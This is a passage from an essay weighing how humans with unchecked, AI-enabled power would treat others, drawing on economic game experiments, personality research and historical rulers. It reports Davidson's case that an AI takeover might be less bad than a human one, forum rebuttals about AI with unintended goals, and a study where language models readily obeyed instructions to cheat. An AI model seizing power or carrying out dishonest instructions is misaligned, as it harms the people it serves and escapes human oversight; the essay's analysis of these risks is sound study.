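Proposers changed their behaviour before anybody had resisted. In the second round, when nobody had yet heard of the pot, the four conditions didn't differ significantly. In the third round, proposers in the easy condition raised the total they gave away from 56 points to 67, while those in the impossible condition raised it only from 46 to 49. In later rounds, losing their points had no measurable effect on what proposers offered in the next round. They were responding to the threat of resistance, which supports the second step of the constraint-removal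 argument, that the prospect of refusal limits what rulers do.

The threat may also have changed how proposers saw their role. Participants in the easy condition were more likely than those in the hard condition to say that ensuring fairness was their role, and the difference seems to have come mainly from the proposers. They seem to have felt more responsible when the other side could fight back, whereas the work of Handgraaf and colleagues suggests they would feel more responsible when the other side was helpless.

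### Do the two results conflict?

In all the experiments, people who could resist effectively got more than people who could barely resist. The results differ only on what happens when people cannot resist at all. Proposers gave slightly less in the impossible condition than in the hard one, a total of 51.2 points against 52.4, whereas on Handgraaf and colleagues' account they should have given more.

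This is weak evidence against a rise, because each of those conditions had only 16 groups and proposers' offers varied a lot. A rough calculation from the reported spread gives a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so the result is consistent with a true rise of about 10 points in offers to powerless recipients.

The number of recipients might also explain the difference. Gordon and Puurtinen cite evidence that people behave more selfishly towards larger groups, and it is probably easier to feel responsible for one stranger than for three. If that's the reason, a ruler with millions of subjects might treat them even more selfishly. Or the guaranteed 10 points may have reassured proposers that nobody would leave with nothing. A feeling of responsibility doesn't seem to have worn off over the 20 rounds, because offers showed no clear trend.

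Both experiments count against the claim that people are fair only out of fear. In the easy condition, recipients got about 12 points more than the guaranteed minimum. In the impossible condition, where recipients could not resist and proposers had nothing to fear, recipients still got 7 points more than the minimum, nearly 60 percent of the extra amount in the easy condition.

### Giving when nobody can refuse

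Gordon and Puurtinen's impossible condition is a dictator game with three recipients. In *Dictator Games* (2011), Christoph Engel pooled more than a hundred experiments with the ordinary version, which has one recipient. On average, proposers gave away a little over a quarter of the money, but more than a third gave nothing.

The people who gave nothing are a problem for the argument that a ruler would be generous because giving costs him little. That argument works only if he cares at least slightly about his subjects. But someone who gives nothing out of $10 might still give something out of $1 trillion.

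There is some evidence that people share more when they become rich by luck. *Influences of a Luck Game on Offers in Ultimatum and Dictator Games* describes an experiment where some proposers doubled their money in a game of chance before deciding how much to share. In the dictator game, they gave away about 37 percent, compared with 27 percent among proposers whose money hadn't changed. Since they also had twice as much to share, their recipients got nearly three times as many tokens. In the ultimatum game, however, good luck made proposers more selfish.

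That is encouraging if the ruler thinks of his machines as a windfall. But other experiments have found that people give less when they feel entitled to the money, and a man who has built an AI company or seized a state will probably think he deserves what he has.

### When people can take as well as give

In an ordinary dictator game, the worst a proposer can do is give nothing, but rulers can do worse. John List added a worse option in *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (2007) by letting some proposers take money that already belonged to the other player.

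Most proposers gave something in the ordinary version. When they could also take one dollar, only about half as many gave anything. When they could take all five of the other player's dollars, few gave and many took. Nicholas Bardsley also found that the option to take could lead people to take money instead of giving it. In *Dictator Game Giving* (2008), he argues that much of the usual generosity may be an artefact of the experiment. A student who receives some money and a form asking how much she would like to give away can guess what the experiment is about, and she may guess differently if the form also mentions taking.

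If Bardsley is right, the average gift of a quarter is weak evidence of how people treat the powerless outside the laboratory, where no experimenter hints that they ought to share and a ruler can take everything his subjects own.

But List also ran a version in which both players had worked for their money. Most proposers then neither gave nor took. They seem to have respected a stranger's earnings even though nobody could have stopped them from taking the money. A ruler who behaved this way might leave farmers on their land and otherwise ignore them.

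### When nobody is watching

Proposers also offer less when they are more anonymous. Vravosinos and Konstantinou describe experiments in which Hoffman and colleagues found this by varying how well the experimenter could tell what each proposer had done.

Gidseg (2025), in *The Allures of Power*, describes an experiment by Dana and colleagues on the same problem. Proposers decided how to split $10 and then got the chance to leave the game with $9, which would give the recipient nothing. Leaving made no sense for a generous proposer, or for a greedy one, who could have stayed and kept all $10. Yet some people left, and far fewer did so when the recipient would never see the game's instructions. Apparently they didn't much want to share, but they were willing to give up a dollar so that a stranger wouldn't know they had refused to.

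A ruler can't hide the way these proposers could, because everybody knows who is in charge. If he dislikes being thought mean, he might treat people well even though they can't punish him. But he could hide particular acts, or arrange never to hear what people think of him.

### Higher stakes

The sums in these games are mostly small, and generosity might disappear with larger ones. In *Stake Size Effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game Offers* (2019), Andrea Larney and colleagues pooled experiments with different stakes and found that proposers in dictator games give a slightly smaller share when there is more to divide.

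Ryan Dwyer and colleagues studied a much larger sum in *Are People Generous When the Financial Stakes Are High?* (2023). Two wealthy donors gave 200 people in seven countries $10,000 each to spend almost however they liked. On average, the recipients spent well over half of it on things that benefited other people. The half who had to describe their spending publicly on Twitter were about as generous as the half who had to keep it private.

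This suggests that generosity doesn't depend on small sums or an audience, though the researchers still knew what everyone had bought. Much of the money went to people the participants already knew. A ruler with similar habits would give more to his relatives than to his other subjects.

### Paying for power over others

In the games so far, and in the leader experiments by Bendahan and colleagues, proposers who hurt the other side also made money from it. Elena Pikulina and Chloe Tergiman removed that profit in *Preferences for Power* (2020). As Gidseg explains, players could pay a fee to set another person's earnings anywhere between $0 and $16.30. They gained only the power to decide. A substantial minority paid, and some seemed to value the power for its own sake.

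Gidseg's own experiment let people choose how much power to buy. Two players start with $12.30 each. One of them can spend an amount $s$ of up to $2, and may then raise the partner's earnings by up to $us$ or lower them by up to $ds$. The multipliers $u$ and $d$ change from round to round. If both are 4, spending $2 allows the buyer to set the partner's earnings anywhere from $4.30 to $20.30. Gidseg sorted people by what they did over 11 rounds:

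| Type | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Capricious | 37% | Raised the partner's earnings at least once and lowered them at least once |
| Benevolent | 28% | Raised them at least once, never lowered them |
| Selfish | 24% | Bought power no more than once |
| Malevolent | 10% | Lowered them at least once, never raised them |

About three-quarters of the participants bought power at least twice, although it could only make them poorer. Including the selfish participants who bought it once, about 84 percent bought it at some point.

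Many participants seem to have liked having the power more than what they did with it. They often bought a wider range of options than they used. Many paid as much to control their partner's worthless "points" as to control money. When they later chose directly between two outcomes, they often preferred the one in which nobody had bought power.

This is direct evidence of an intrinsic motive to hold power, and the motive to hurt people is present too. Almost half the participants paid at least once to make a stranger poorer. But in 3 of the 11 rounds $u$ was zero, so participants could use their power only to lower their partner's earnings. A student who tried out the power in every round from boredom or curiosity would count as capricious. On average, capricious participants left their partners slightly better off.

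Power was also cheap. Gidseg paid each participant for only one of the experiment's 50 rounds, chosen at random, so spending $2 in a round cost a participant 4 cents on average.

The malevolent tenth look more worrying. Those who played for money first bought much less power when they could affect only points, which suggests that they cared about the harm and not just about being in control. But some may only have disliked being behind, since anyone who bought power ended up with less than $12.30 and could close the gap by lowering the partner's earnings. Even the worst-treated partners left with several dollars, so we can't infer from the 10 percent how many people would torture a prisoner.

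The benevolent participants also liked power, and paid as much for control over points as for control over money. So a ruler can love power for its own sake without wanting to hurt anyone. He would be unlikely to give it up, so his subjects would remain dominated, but he might not tyrannize them.

### Acting through machines

A ruler with an army of machines wouldn't have to hurt anyone himself. People already behave differently when they act through somebody else. In *Strategic delegation*, Fershtman and Gneezy (2001) found that proposers in an ultimatum game got a larger share when a delegate played for them.

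Nils Köbis and colleagues tested how delegating to machines affects honesty in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025). Participants earned more for reporting higher rolls of a die, so they could profit by lying. Almost all of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. Others told a machine how to report by giving it explicit rules, choosing the data it learned from, or setting a dial between accuracy and profit. Cheating was most common among those who used the dial, most of whom cheated.

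The dial lets a person benefit from a lie without telling anyone to lie. Similarly, a ruler could tell his machines to keep a province quiet without ever ordering a beating. In the earlier example of a leader deciding whether to take his followers' money, this would lower $k$, his fixed reluctance to do anything shabby. He turned down a gain of 50 points because $k$ was 40. If acting through a machine reduced $k$ to 15, he would take the money, even though he cared about his followers just as much.

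Köbis and colleagues also had participants write instructions for either a human agent or a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Participants didn't consistently ask the models to cheat more than they asked people to, but the models were far more likely to carry out instructions to cheat as much as possible. Explicit prohibitions reduced this obedience but usually didn't eliminate it. Newer models may behave differently from those in the study.

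The study fits the worry that machines would free rulers from refusals, and it raises the further worry that rulers might ask for worse things when they can ask vaguely. But lying about a die roll cost only the researchers money, and cheating people out of a few coins is much less serious than having them beaten. The participants also had no victim in front of them, whereas Handgraaf and colleagues' proposers had to decide exactly how much someone who depended on them would get. A ruler who only sets a dial might never think about his subjects long enough to feel responsible for them.

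## Who would end up with such power?

Experimenters usually assign power at random, but dictators don't get it that way. An unconstrained ruler would have wanted the position, or at least kept it when it came, and overcome everyone who tried to stop them. If cruel people are more likely to do both, the behaviour of the average student in these experiments would lead us to underestimate the risk of tyranny.

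Psychologists use the name *dark triad* for three traits linked to exploiting others: narcissism (a grand view of oneself and a hunger for admiration), Machiavellianism (a habit of manipulating people) and psychopathy (a lack of empathy and remorse). Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of people have these traits strongly. If they are $a$ times as likely as others to try for absolute power, and $b$ times as likely to succeed when they try, their share among rulers is

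$$\frac{0.02ab}{0.02ab + 0.98}$$

| How much likelier to try ($a$) | How much likelier to succeed ($b$) | Share of rulers with dark traits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 10 | 1 | 17% |
| 10 | 3 | 38% |
| 10 | 10 | 67% |

Even if people with dark traits are ten times as likely to seek such power, about five in six rulers would not have those traits. But a one in six chance of a ruler who does is a lot to accept if nobody can ever remove him. The others could still be fanatics, or not care much about anyone.

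### Davidson's comparison

Davidson thinks $a$ is large. People vary enormously in how moral they are, he says, and the sort of person who might seize power for himself and a small group is probably self-obsessed, with dark triad traits. He is comparing a human who uses AI to take over the world with AI systems that take over for themselves.

He expects a typical future AI to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and everyday life still does. Developers can instead reward an AI for kindness, and can monitor its behaviour and even its thinking much more closely than society monitors a person. But most AIs and most people would never seize power, so the typical ones aren't the right ones to compare.

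AI systems could have better values than humans on average, even if the AI systems that would seize power have worse values than the humans who would. For example, suppose moral values are scored so that humans average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, while AI systems average 1 with a standard deviation of 3, because nobody knows how they will turn out. If both groups follow bell curves, and everyone scoring below −2 seizes power and nobody else does, the average human usurper scores about −2.4 and the average AI usurper about −3.6.

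Davidson draws a graph with this shape and then says it isn't quite right, because whether an AI seizes power depends mostly on its respect for law, property and other people's freedom, and only somewhat on its long-term goals. An AI that takes over lacks that respect, but its goals might still be decent. He makes this point only about AI, though it seems to apply to humans too. A person might break the law to gain power because she is certain she would use it well.

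He leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad, partly because he expects the AI to be more competent and so to avoid enormous mistakes. He admits a weakness in his case, which is that developers may train future systems largely on automated tasks that reward success and much less on kindness.

Readers on LessWrong, a forum for discussing AI and rationality, mostly attacked the AI half of Davidson's argument. One pointed out that training often gives AI systems goals quite different from those their trainers intended. An AI with unpredictable goals could easily wipe out humanity, which hardly any competent human wants to do. If so, an AI takeover could be far worse than Davidson thinks, without human usurpers being any better.

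### Which dark traits would still matter

Davidson's hope that a ruler of the world would have less to gain from mistreating people is most plausible if the ruler is Machiavellian. Someone who lies to win promotions has little to gain from lying once nobody ranks above him.

The other two traits fit less well. A psychopath would still lack empathy, so he might neglect his subjects once he no longer needed them. A narcissist would still want admiration, so he might build hospitals to earn it or jail people who mocked him.

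Davidson worries most about sadism and revenge. An AI with strange goals might harm people who got in its way, but it would have no particular wish to make them suffer, and developers will try to avoid training it to have one. Some humans do have that wish, and a ruler whose power was secure could act on it more easily.

Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus tested students' appetite for cruelty in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (2013). In one experiment, students could blast an innocent opponent with loud noise. When this took no effort, students who scored high on sadism or dark triad traits did it more. When students first had to do a dull task to earn the chance, only those who scored high on sadism were willing to work for it.

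This suggests that many people who would hurt someone if it were easy don't because it takes effort. A ruler with obedient machines would find it very easy. But the samples were small and made up of students, and a blast of noise is far less severe than torture.

On LessWrong, one commenter argued that conquerors have been nice to some people because they needed them. The commenter thought Hitler protected his inner circle for practical reasons, and might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone at will. Another replied that once people's physical needs are met, most of what they want, whether it's love or having everyone cower, has to come from other living people. The first commenter wasn't reassured, arguing that dictators commonly get what they want through fear and that AI companions might please a ruler just as well as human ones.

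The reply gives a ruler a reason to keep people alive, but no reason to treat them well. A third commenter hoped that distance would protect most people, since few power-seekers have strong preferences about what happens in other galaxies. Life would then be worst close to the dictator. Another commenter objected that most people have opinions on how everyone ought to live, and some of those opinions are ugly. A fanatic who could enforce his creed everywhere would have no reason to spare people who live far away.

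### Do ruthless people rise?

In *Reducing Long-Term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that ruthless people are more likely than others to reach high office. They define malevolent people as those who combine dark triad traits with sadism, and they think Hitler, Stalin and Mao fit the description. They are especially concerned about malevolent people with enough self-control to hide it. Hitler, Stalin and Mao are good evidence that such rulers can do immense harm, but poor evidence of how common such people are among rulers, because the three were selected from the worst dictators in history.

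Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, compared a wider range of leaders. More than 1,800 scholars rated the personalities of 157 leaders who had competed in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019. Nai and Toros classed 14 as having autocratic tendencies, including Vladimir Putin, Donald Trump, Jair Bolsonaro and Viktor Orbán. The 14 scored significantly lower than the others on agreeableness and emotional stability, and significantly higher on the dark triad.

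But the scholars were judging these leaders from a distance, and a scholar who dislikes a leader's politics may also rate him as a nastier person. They also knew how he had behaved in office, so a low score for agreeableness may only reflect the same conduct that got him classed as an autocrat. These leaders were also constrained by rivals and elections. Trump lost an election in 2020 and Bolsonaro lost one in 2022.

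The pattern also seems limited to men. According to ASCoR (2020), the communication research school in Amsterdam where Nai works, only male leaders combined high dark triad scores with low scores on desirable traits. Angela Merkel and Jacinda Ardern scored very high on the desirable traits and somewhat lower on the dark ones. Nai isn't sure why. Women and men may differ in personality, or the few women who get through a process that works against them may be unusual.

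Dark traits might also help candidates win. In a separate analysis of 122 candidates in 55 national elections, Nai found that those who did better tended to be more conscientious, more open to experience and more psychopathic. Party members and donors had already chosen these candidates, so the result applies only to people who had passed that selection.

Ordinary workplaces look less worrying. Two studies in *People with disagreeable personalities* (Anderson and colleagues, 2020) measured how selfish, combative and manipulative students were before they started their careers, then checked about 14 years later how much power each had at work. The disagreeable people had no more power than anyone else. Measuring personality first rules out the possibility that having power at work had made people disagreeable.

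Nasty people had no less power than nice ones, either. If they rise just as often, companies aren't screening them out, and a large company will have about as many nasty bosses as if it chose its bosses by lottery. Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé pooled earlier research in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019) and found that psychopathic people were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly worse at leading.

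The most encouraging evidence is from Sweden. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) compared Sweden's municipal politicians with the rest of the population, using records that covered everyone. For men, they had the results of military tests taken at age 18, which included an intelligence score and a psychologist's rating of leadership ability. They found that the politicians were "significantly smarter and better leaders" than the population, as they put it in an earlier draft. Economists have reason to expect politics to attract mediocre people instead, because someone with a poor career gives up less by entering it. The politicians also scored higher than people from similar families, so they weren't just the children of the elite.

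This is evidence about competence, which is as useful to a tyrant as to anyone else. A psychologist who rates a recruit's ability to hold a group together isn't measuring whether the recruit would be kind to people who had no power over him. And Swedish municipal politicians usually work part-time and can't do much harm to anybody, so a would-be dictator has little reason to seek the job.

### When a usurper needs fewer friends

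Anderson's team also worked out why disagreeable people gained no advantage. Their aggression helped them, but they were less generous and made fewer allies, which cancelled out the benefit. Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that the findings don't directly concern electoral politics, but that strong alliances matter for power "in all areas of life".

An AI-enabled coup might be an exception. A usurper who can use machines in place of officers and officials no longer has to be someone people will follow. His aggression would still help him, but his lack of friends would hurt him less, so $b$ in the formula would go up. The need for human cooperation may therefore have kept some people from becoming rulers, because nobody trusted them enough to help.

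A commenter on the essay *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)* expects AI to favour different traits in those who take power. The commenter agrees that past dictators tended to have dark traits, but argues that taking over with AI may require less political manoeuvring and less will to dominate others, and more technical foresight and a better grasp of how much is at stake. The commenter, who has a low opinion of the average person's values, therefore finds it unclear whether such a dictator's values would be worse.

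Both arguments could be right, since a coup that doesn't need allies wouldn't need a bully to keep them in line. But they are mostly about which skills help someone succeed, while Davidson's argument is mostly about who would try. Foresight doesn't answer his argument, because even a brilliant engineer who sees what is at stake still has to decide to put himself above everyone else.

How the ruler gains control of the AI also matters. One reader of Davidson's essay thought that if AI companies guarded their models badly, the person who ended up in control would probably be someone able and willing to break into a large company or the US government. The reader expected the typical result to be worse than a typical AI takeover. If the companies guarded their models well, control would stay with whoever already ran the project, a group the reader thought much more promising.

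Even someone who got such power by accident would have to decide whether to keep it. If ten decent people each came into unchecked power, and four gave it back because they thought nobody should have it, the remaining six would, on average, object less to domination than the original ten. They might be perfectly kind, but they would trust themselves with everyone else's freedom.

### Rulers by birth

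Inheritance is the closest historical equivalent to choosing rulers by lottery. A king's eldest son doesn't have to want the throne or outwit anyone to get it. If ambition makes rulers cruel, hereditary monarchs should be less cruel than men who fought their way to power.

Syria's last two dictators show that an accidental ruler can be as brutal as a usurper when he is in danger. Hafez al-Assad, an air force officer, took power in a coup in 1970. His son Bashar was training as an eye doctor in London when his elder brother, the intended heir, died in a car crash in 1994. Bashar became president in 2000, and many people hoped he would be gentler than his father. After protests broke out in 2011, his forces bombed Syrian cities and tortured thousands of prisoners to death, and the war killed far more people than his father's worst massacre. Because Bashar had a rebellion to fear, his case is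 weaker evidence about how an accidental ruler would behave when safe.

Kings weren't safe either. In *Killing Kings* (2011), the criminologist Manuel Eisner studied 1,513 European monarchs who reigned between 600 and 1800 and found that about 15 percent of them were murdered.

Not all heirs were chosen by chance, either. Ottoman princes used to compete for the throne, and the winner had his brothers killed. When Mehmed III became sultan in 1595, he had nineteen brothers strangled. In the next century, the court began to confine princes to the palace and usually gave the throne to the eldest man in the dynasty. This removed the reward for killing one's brothers, but confinement could leave a prince unfit to rule. Ibrahim, who became sultan in 1640, had spent years confined and expecting to be executed, and he ruled so erratically that his own officials deposed him and had him strangled. A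 prince who grows up flattered or threatened in a palace isn't much like a person picked at random.

The best statistical evidence on hereditary rulers is about their ability. In *History's Masters*, Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer compare European monarchs from the tenth to the eighteenth century. Intermarriage among royal families left some heirs badly inbred, which tended to make them less able for reasons unrelated to the state of the country. Ottinger and Voigtländer found that states did much better under abler monarchs when the monarch was largely unconstrained, but that ability made no difference where a parliament could check him.

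So a country with an unchecked king depended heavily on an accident of birth. The study doesn't test whether the same was true of his kindness, though it would be natural to expect so. It measures a reign's success partly by whether the state gained territory, so a talented conqueror counts as successful regardless of what the people he conquered thought of him.

In *Mental and Moral Heredity in Royalty* (1906), Frederick Adams Woods graded members of Europe's ruling families on their morals and intellect, using what biographers had written about them. He graded them against one another, so his scores can't show whether royalty as a whole was better or worse than usurpers or anyone else. A fair test would compare hereditary rulers with usurpers who had similar power and similar enemies, and historians would have to agree on how to score cruelty.

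One clear benefit of inherited rule has been that a terrible king eventually dies, and his heir may be more ordinary. A commenter on Davidson's essay counts this among the advantages of a human dictator over an AI, since the dictator's descendants have a decent chance of wanting things to go well. Another commenter replied that a ruler with very advanced AI might never die. In that case, no heir would replace him.

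### The likely holders

Forethought names three groups as most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup: heads of state, military officials, and leaders of the companies or projects that build the most advanced AI. All have already been through some kind of selection. An elected president has won over voters, a general has spent decades taking orders, and a company founder has persuaded investors and engineers to back him. A founder can also be hard to remove. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, controls a majority of the votes at Meta.

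Some of these people have discussed sole control directly. In September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were negotiating a plan to turn the nonprofit into a company, Ilya Sutskever emailed Elon Musk and Sam Altman on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman. He wrote that the proposed structure could give Musk "unilateral absolute control" over AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks). OpenAI's goal was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", he said, so it was a bad idea to create a structure that would let Musk become a dictator if he chose to. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. The email became public in 2024 through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

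According to the same email, Musk had said he did not want to control the final AGI. Earlier that month, he had written that he would control the company initially but that this would change quickly. He had in mind a board of about twelve people, or perhaps sixteen if the board ended up deciding the fate of the world. In October 2025, he told Tesla investors that he wasn't comfortable building a "robot army" without a strong influence over it, but said shareholders should be able to fire him if he went insane.

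Altman said in 2023 that people shouldn't trust any one person with AI, and he pointed out that OpenAI's board could fire him. Amodei said in a 2025 television interview that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He also said that nobody should have a monopoly on it and that Russia would share what it learned.

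None of this shows what any of them would do with unchecked power. Someone planning a dictatorship has as much reason to deny wanting one as someone who dreads it. A willingness to sign away power is better evidence, but even that can mislead. OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023, and he was back within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board's power to dismiss him depended on other people's willingness to go along with it.

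The 2017 email also shows that people can seek control for reasons unrelated to dark traits. Sutskever wrote that Musk feared an AGI dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the head of the rival company DeepMind, and that he and Brockman shared the fear. Someone who races for control to keep it from a rival may be decent, and if many of those who try are like this, $a$ is smaller than Davidson thinks. But that reason would disappear once the rival had lost. The winner would then have to decide whether to give the power back, and nobody could force them to.

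## Have rulers without serious rivals ever held back?

A few rulers have given up power when nobody seemed able to make them, and others have kept it but used it more gently than they could have. These cases count against the idea that anyone who can safely oppress people will do it. How much they count depends on who could still have stopped the ruler, what he refrained from doing, and why. It also depends on what he did to people while he ruled, because several of the rulers most famous for restraint killed or expelled a great many.

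### Sulla's resignation

The Roman general Lucius Cornelius Sulla won a civil war in 82 BC and made himself dictator. Romans had previously used that office only in emergencies and for six months at a time, but Sulla took it with no time limit. Appian writes in *Civil Wars* that Sulla was in fact a king or tyrant, who held power by force and arranged a vote for appearances.

Sulla published lists of people whom anyone could kill for a reward, a practice called *proscription*. Many of the victims had never fought him, according to an ancient complaint translated in Sententiae Antiquae's *Sulla As Dictator and the Evils of Civil War*. The state sold their property and barred their children from public office. By Appian's count, Sulla killed or banished ninety senators, fifteen former consuls and 2,600 knights (the wealthy class below the senators).

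He then resigned in 79 BC. He sent away his bodyguard and his official attendants, who carried axes, offered to explain his actions to anyone who asked, and walked around the forum as a private citizen.

It is hard to name anyone who could have forced Sulla out of the dictatorship, but he gave up less protection by resigning than it seems. Appian thinks people left him alone because they were still in awe of him. According to the popular history site Imperium Romanum, he had also freed about 10,000 young slaves belonging to his victims and given them his family name, which secured him against revolts in the city. Most of his enemies were dead, and tens of thousands of his veterans lived on land he had confiscated for them, which they stood to lose if the remaining enemies came back.

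Appian says Sulla gave up power because he had had enough of it. *The lex Valeria and Sulla's empowerment as dictator (82-79 BCE)* (Vervaet, 2004) reports Sulla's own explanation, that he had restored the Republic. Both could be true. Sulla had rewritten the constitution to strengthen the Senate, he was about sixty, and he died the next year.

So Sulla didn't want to dominate people forever, but he did want to hurt them, and he resigned after he had killed the people he wanted to kill. According to the biographer Suetonius, Julius Caesar later said Sulla's resignation showed that he didn't know his political ABC. Caesar made himself dictator for life.

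### Diocletian's vegetables

Diocletian became Roman emperor in 284, after fifty years in which soldiers and rivals had killed most of his predecessors. He divided the work among four emperors, with himself as the senior. In 305 he abdicated, made his co-emperor Maximian do the same, and moved to a palace on the Adriatic coast. When Maximian and others later urged him to return, he reportedly answered that they wouldn't ask if they could see the vegetables he had planted.

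Two years before he retired, Diocletian began the worst persecution of Christians in Roman history. He ordered officials to demolish churches and burn scriptures, then to imprison the clergy. By 304 everyone had to sacrifice to the gods, and officials tortured or executed many Christians who refused.

Unlike Sulla, Diocletian had a colleague with an army. The Christian writer Lactantius claims that Galerius, one of the junior emperors, bullied Diocletian into resigning by threatening civil war. Lactantius loathed both men and can't have heard their private conversations, so this is weak evidence. But Diocletian had been so ill that winter that people thought he had died, so he may not have had much choice if Galerius did threaten him. However, he must have started building the palace years earlier, which suggests he had long meant to retire.

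Diocletian's retirement also shows why other rulers might not want to retire. When one of the new emperors mistreated his daughter Valeria, Diocletian asked repeatedly for her return, without success. After Diocletian died, another emperor had Valeria and her mother beheaded. Xenophon's Hiero thought that his crimes made retirement impossible, but Diocletian's family suffered because he had given up power, even though nobody was taking revenge for anything he had done.

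### Washington and the people he owned

George Washington commanded the American army through the War of Independence and resigned in December 1783. He had rebuked an officer who suggested he become king, and had talked unpaid officers out of defying Congress. He later left the presidency after two terms, although no law required it.

George Washington never had the means to impose a tyranny on the United States, so he can't be said to have refrained from it. His army was small, unpaid and eager to go home, and the thirteen states had their own governments and militias. An attempt at a crown might well have failed, and he would have lost a reputation he valued enormously. His refusal is decent evidence of what he wanted, since he could have encouraged his officers and waited to see what happened. But it isn't evidence of what he would have done with unlimited power.

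Washington came much closer to having such power at Mount Vernon, his plantation. More than 300 people lived there in slavery in 1799, and he owned 123 of them. The law gave them almost no protection from him. As president he lived in Pennsylvania, where enslaved people could claim their freedom after six months, so he sent the people he held there out of the state before then. Ona Judge, a young woman who served his wife, escaped in 1796, and he spent years trying to recover her. His will freed the people he owned, but only after his wife's death.

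George Washington gave his army back to Congress, but he was much slower to give up power over the people he enslaved, who couldn't resist him and whose work made him money. Profit explains some of this, and a ruler whose machines did the work wouldn't have that motive. But it would be odd to treat his resignation as evidence of his character and ignore his slaveholding.

### Bhutan's fourth king

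Jigme Singye Wangchuck, who became king of Bhutan in 1972, is a better example, because he seems to have pushed democracy on people who didn't want it. According to Facts and Details' *Jigme Singye Wangchuck (King of Bhutan from 1972 to 2006)*, he gave up absolute power in 1998, and the draft constitution he sent to every household in 2005 allowed for his impeachment. It also required kings to retire at 65, as *A Unique Transition to the Democratic Constitutional Monarchy in Bhutan* explains. He abdicated in 2006 at the age of 51, and the first parliamentary elections were held in 2008, according to International IDEA's *Bhutan*.

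*Constitution-Making in Bhutan* describes Bhutan's king as pressing ahead with the transition to democracy despite "palpable opposition from his people". Penjore's *Causes and Conditions of Bhutan's Democratic Transition* notes that writers often describe the transition as happening without internal crisis or outside pressure. Turner, Chuki and Tshering's *Democratization by decree* finds that most of the usual explanations of how countries become democratic don't fit it.

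The same king reigned while Bhutan drove out many Lhotshampa, Nepali-speaking people from the south. Global Issues' *No Homecoming for Bhutanese Refugees* (2011) puts the number driven out at roughly a fifth of the country's population. Human Rights Watch's *Last Hope* (2007) found that the government had arbitrarily stripped tens of thousands of Lhotshampa of citizenship in the early 1990s. The government expelled some, and others fled a campaign of arrests. Officials made people sign forms saying they were leaving voluntarily, and told them to "show your teeth" for the photographs so that they would look happy.

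Bhutan maintains that most of the refugees left voluntarily and renounced their citizenship. Human Rights Watch rejects this on the basis of the refugees' testimony. By 2007 about 106,000 people were living in camps in Nepal, and fifteen rounds of talks between the two governments had returned none of them to Bhutan, according to The Sikkim Project's *The Shadow of Statelessness*. Other countries eventually took in more than 113,000. When the United States deported some of them in 2025, Bhutan turned them away again, as AMES News' *The world's most blighted refugees* (2025) reports. The king offered Bhutanese citizens the vote after his government had decided that many people living in the country were not citizens.

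No group inside Bhutan seems to have been able to force Wangchuck to give up power, but events in neighbouring kingdoms may have worried him. Sikkim had lost its monarchy and become part of India in 1975, after unrest in which its Nepali-speaking majority played a large part. That may help to explain the expulsions. In Nepal, an uprising had stripped the king of his powers a few months before Wangchuck abdicated. A clever monarch could have concluded that it was safest to give up power before anyone demanded it.

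He might also have expected to lose little. The Globalist's *Bhutan the World's Youngest Democracy* argues that the monarchy gave up rule only on paper, and notes that both parties in the first election promised to continue the king's policies. Corbett, Veenendaal and Ugyel, in *Why Monarchy Persists in Small States*, argue that monarchs in very small countries are often personally popular and fairly confident that most subjects won't want to go further than they do. But their comparison also includes Prince Hans-Adam II of Liechtenstein, who used his popularity to increase his power over elected politicians. Ruling a small country seems to have left both men free to choose, but it doesn't explain why they chose differently.

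Foreign Policy In Focus noted at the time that the king had not explained why he abdicated so suddenly. On the evidence, he was sincerely willing to stop dominating the majority, but he also presided over tyranny towards a minority. Rulers of the Gulf states draw a similar line between citizens and migrants, but they never told the migrants, as the king's government told the minority, that they had stopped being citizens.

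### How often do autocrats choose to give up power?

Answering this question requires a full list of cases rather than famous resignations, and the closest thing to one is in *Democracy by mistake* (2020), by the political scientist Daniel Treisman. He began with 316 episodes since 1800 that counted as democratisation under at least one of eight definitions. He dropped 46 because he could find no actual democratic reform, and wrote a history of each of the other 270, using more than 2,000 sources.

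For each episode, Treisman asked whether the people in power had made a mistake that contributed to the outcome. He defined a mistake as choosing an option when a better one was available, which for most rulers was one that gave the regime better odds of survival. A ruler who knowingly risked his position to avoid bloodshed had not made a mistake. Treisman rated his confidence on a five-point scale and counted only mistakes that "probably" or "very probably" mattered. If he found none, he called the democratisation deliberate if the leader was still in power when the reforms were announced, and unavoidable if the leader had already fallen.

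| Path to democracy | Average share | Range across definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate choice | 23% | 14–31% |
| Unavoidable | 3% | 1–6% |
| Mistake | 74% | 67–85% |

These judgements are debatable, since a historian who looks for blunders will usually find some. As a check, an assistant separately classified 14 of the episodes and agreed with Treisman on 13. Many rulers also made several mistakes, so Treisman could be wrong about one mistake without having to reclassify the episode.

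Kindness can't explain all of the 23 percent of episodes that were deliberate, because foreign occupation and international pressure lie behind some of them. Treisman also tested five theories of why rulers might share power on purpose, all based on self-interest, such as heading off a revolution or persuading citizens to fight in a war. He found that 29 percent of all episodes, including some that began with a mistake, fitted at least one of these theories. In Asterisk's *Democracy by Mistake*, Treisman cites F. W. de Klerk giving up apartheid in South Africa as a deliberate choice, and says that fear of unrest was a powerful motive.

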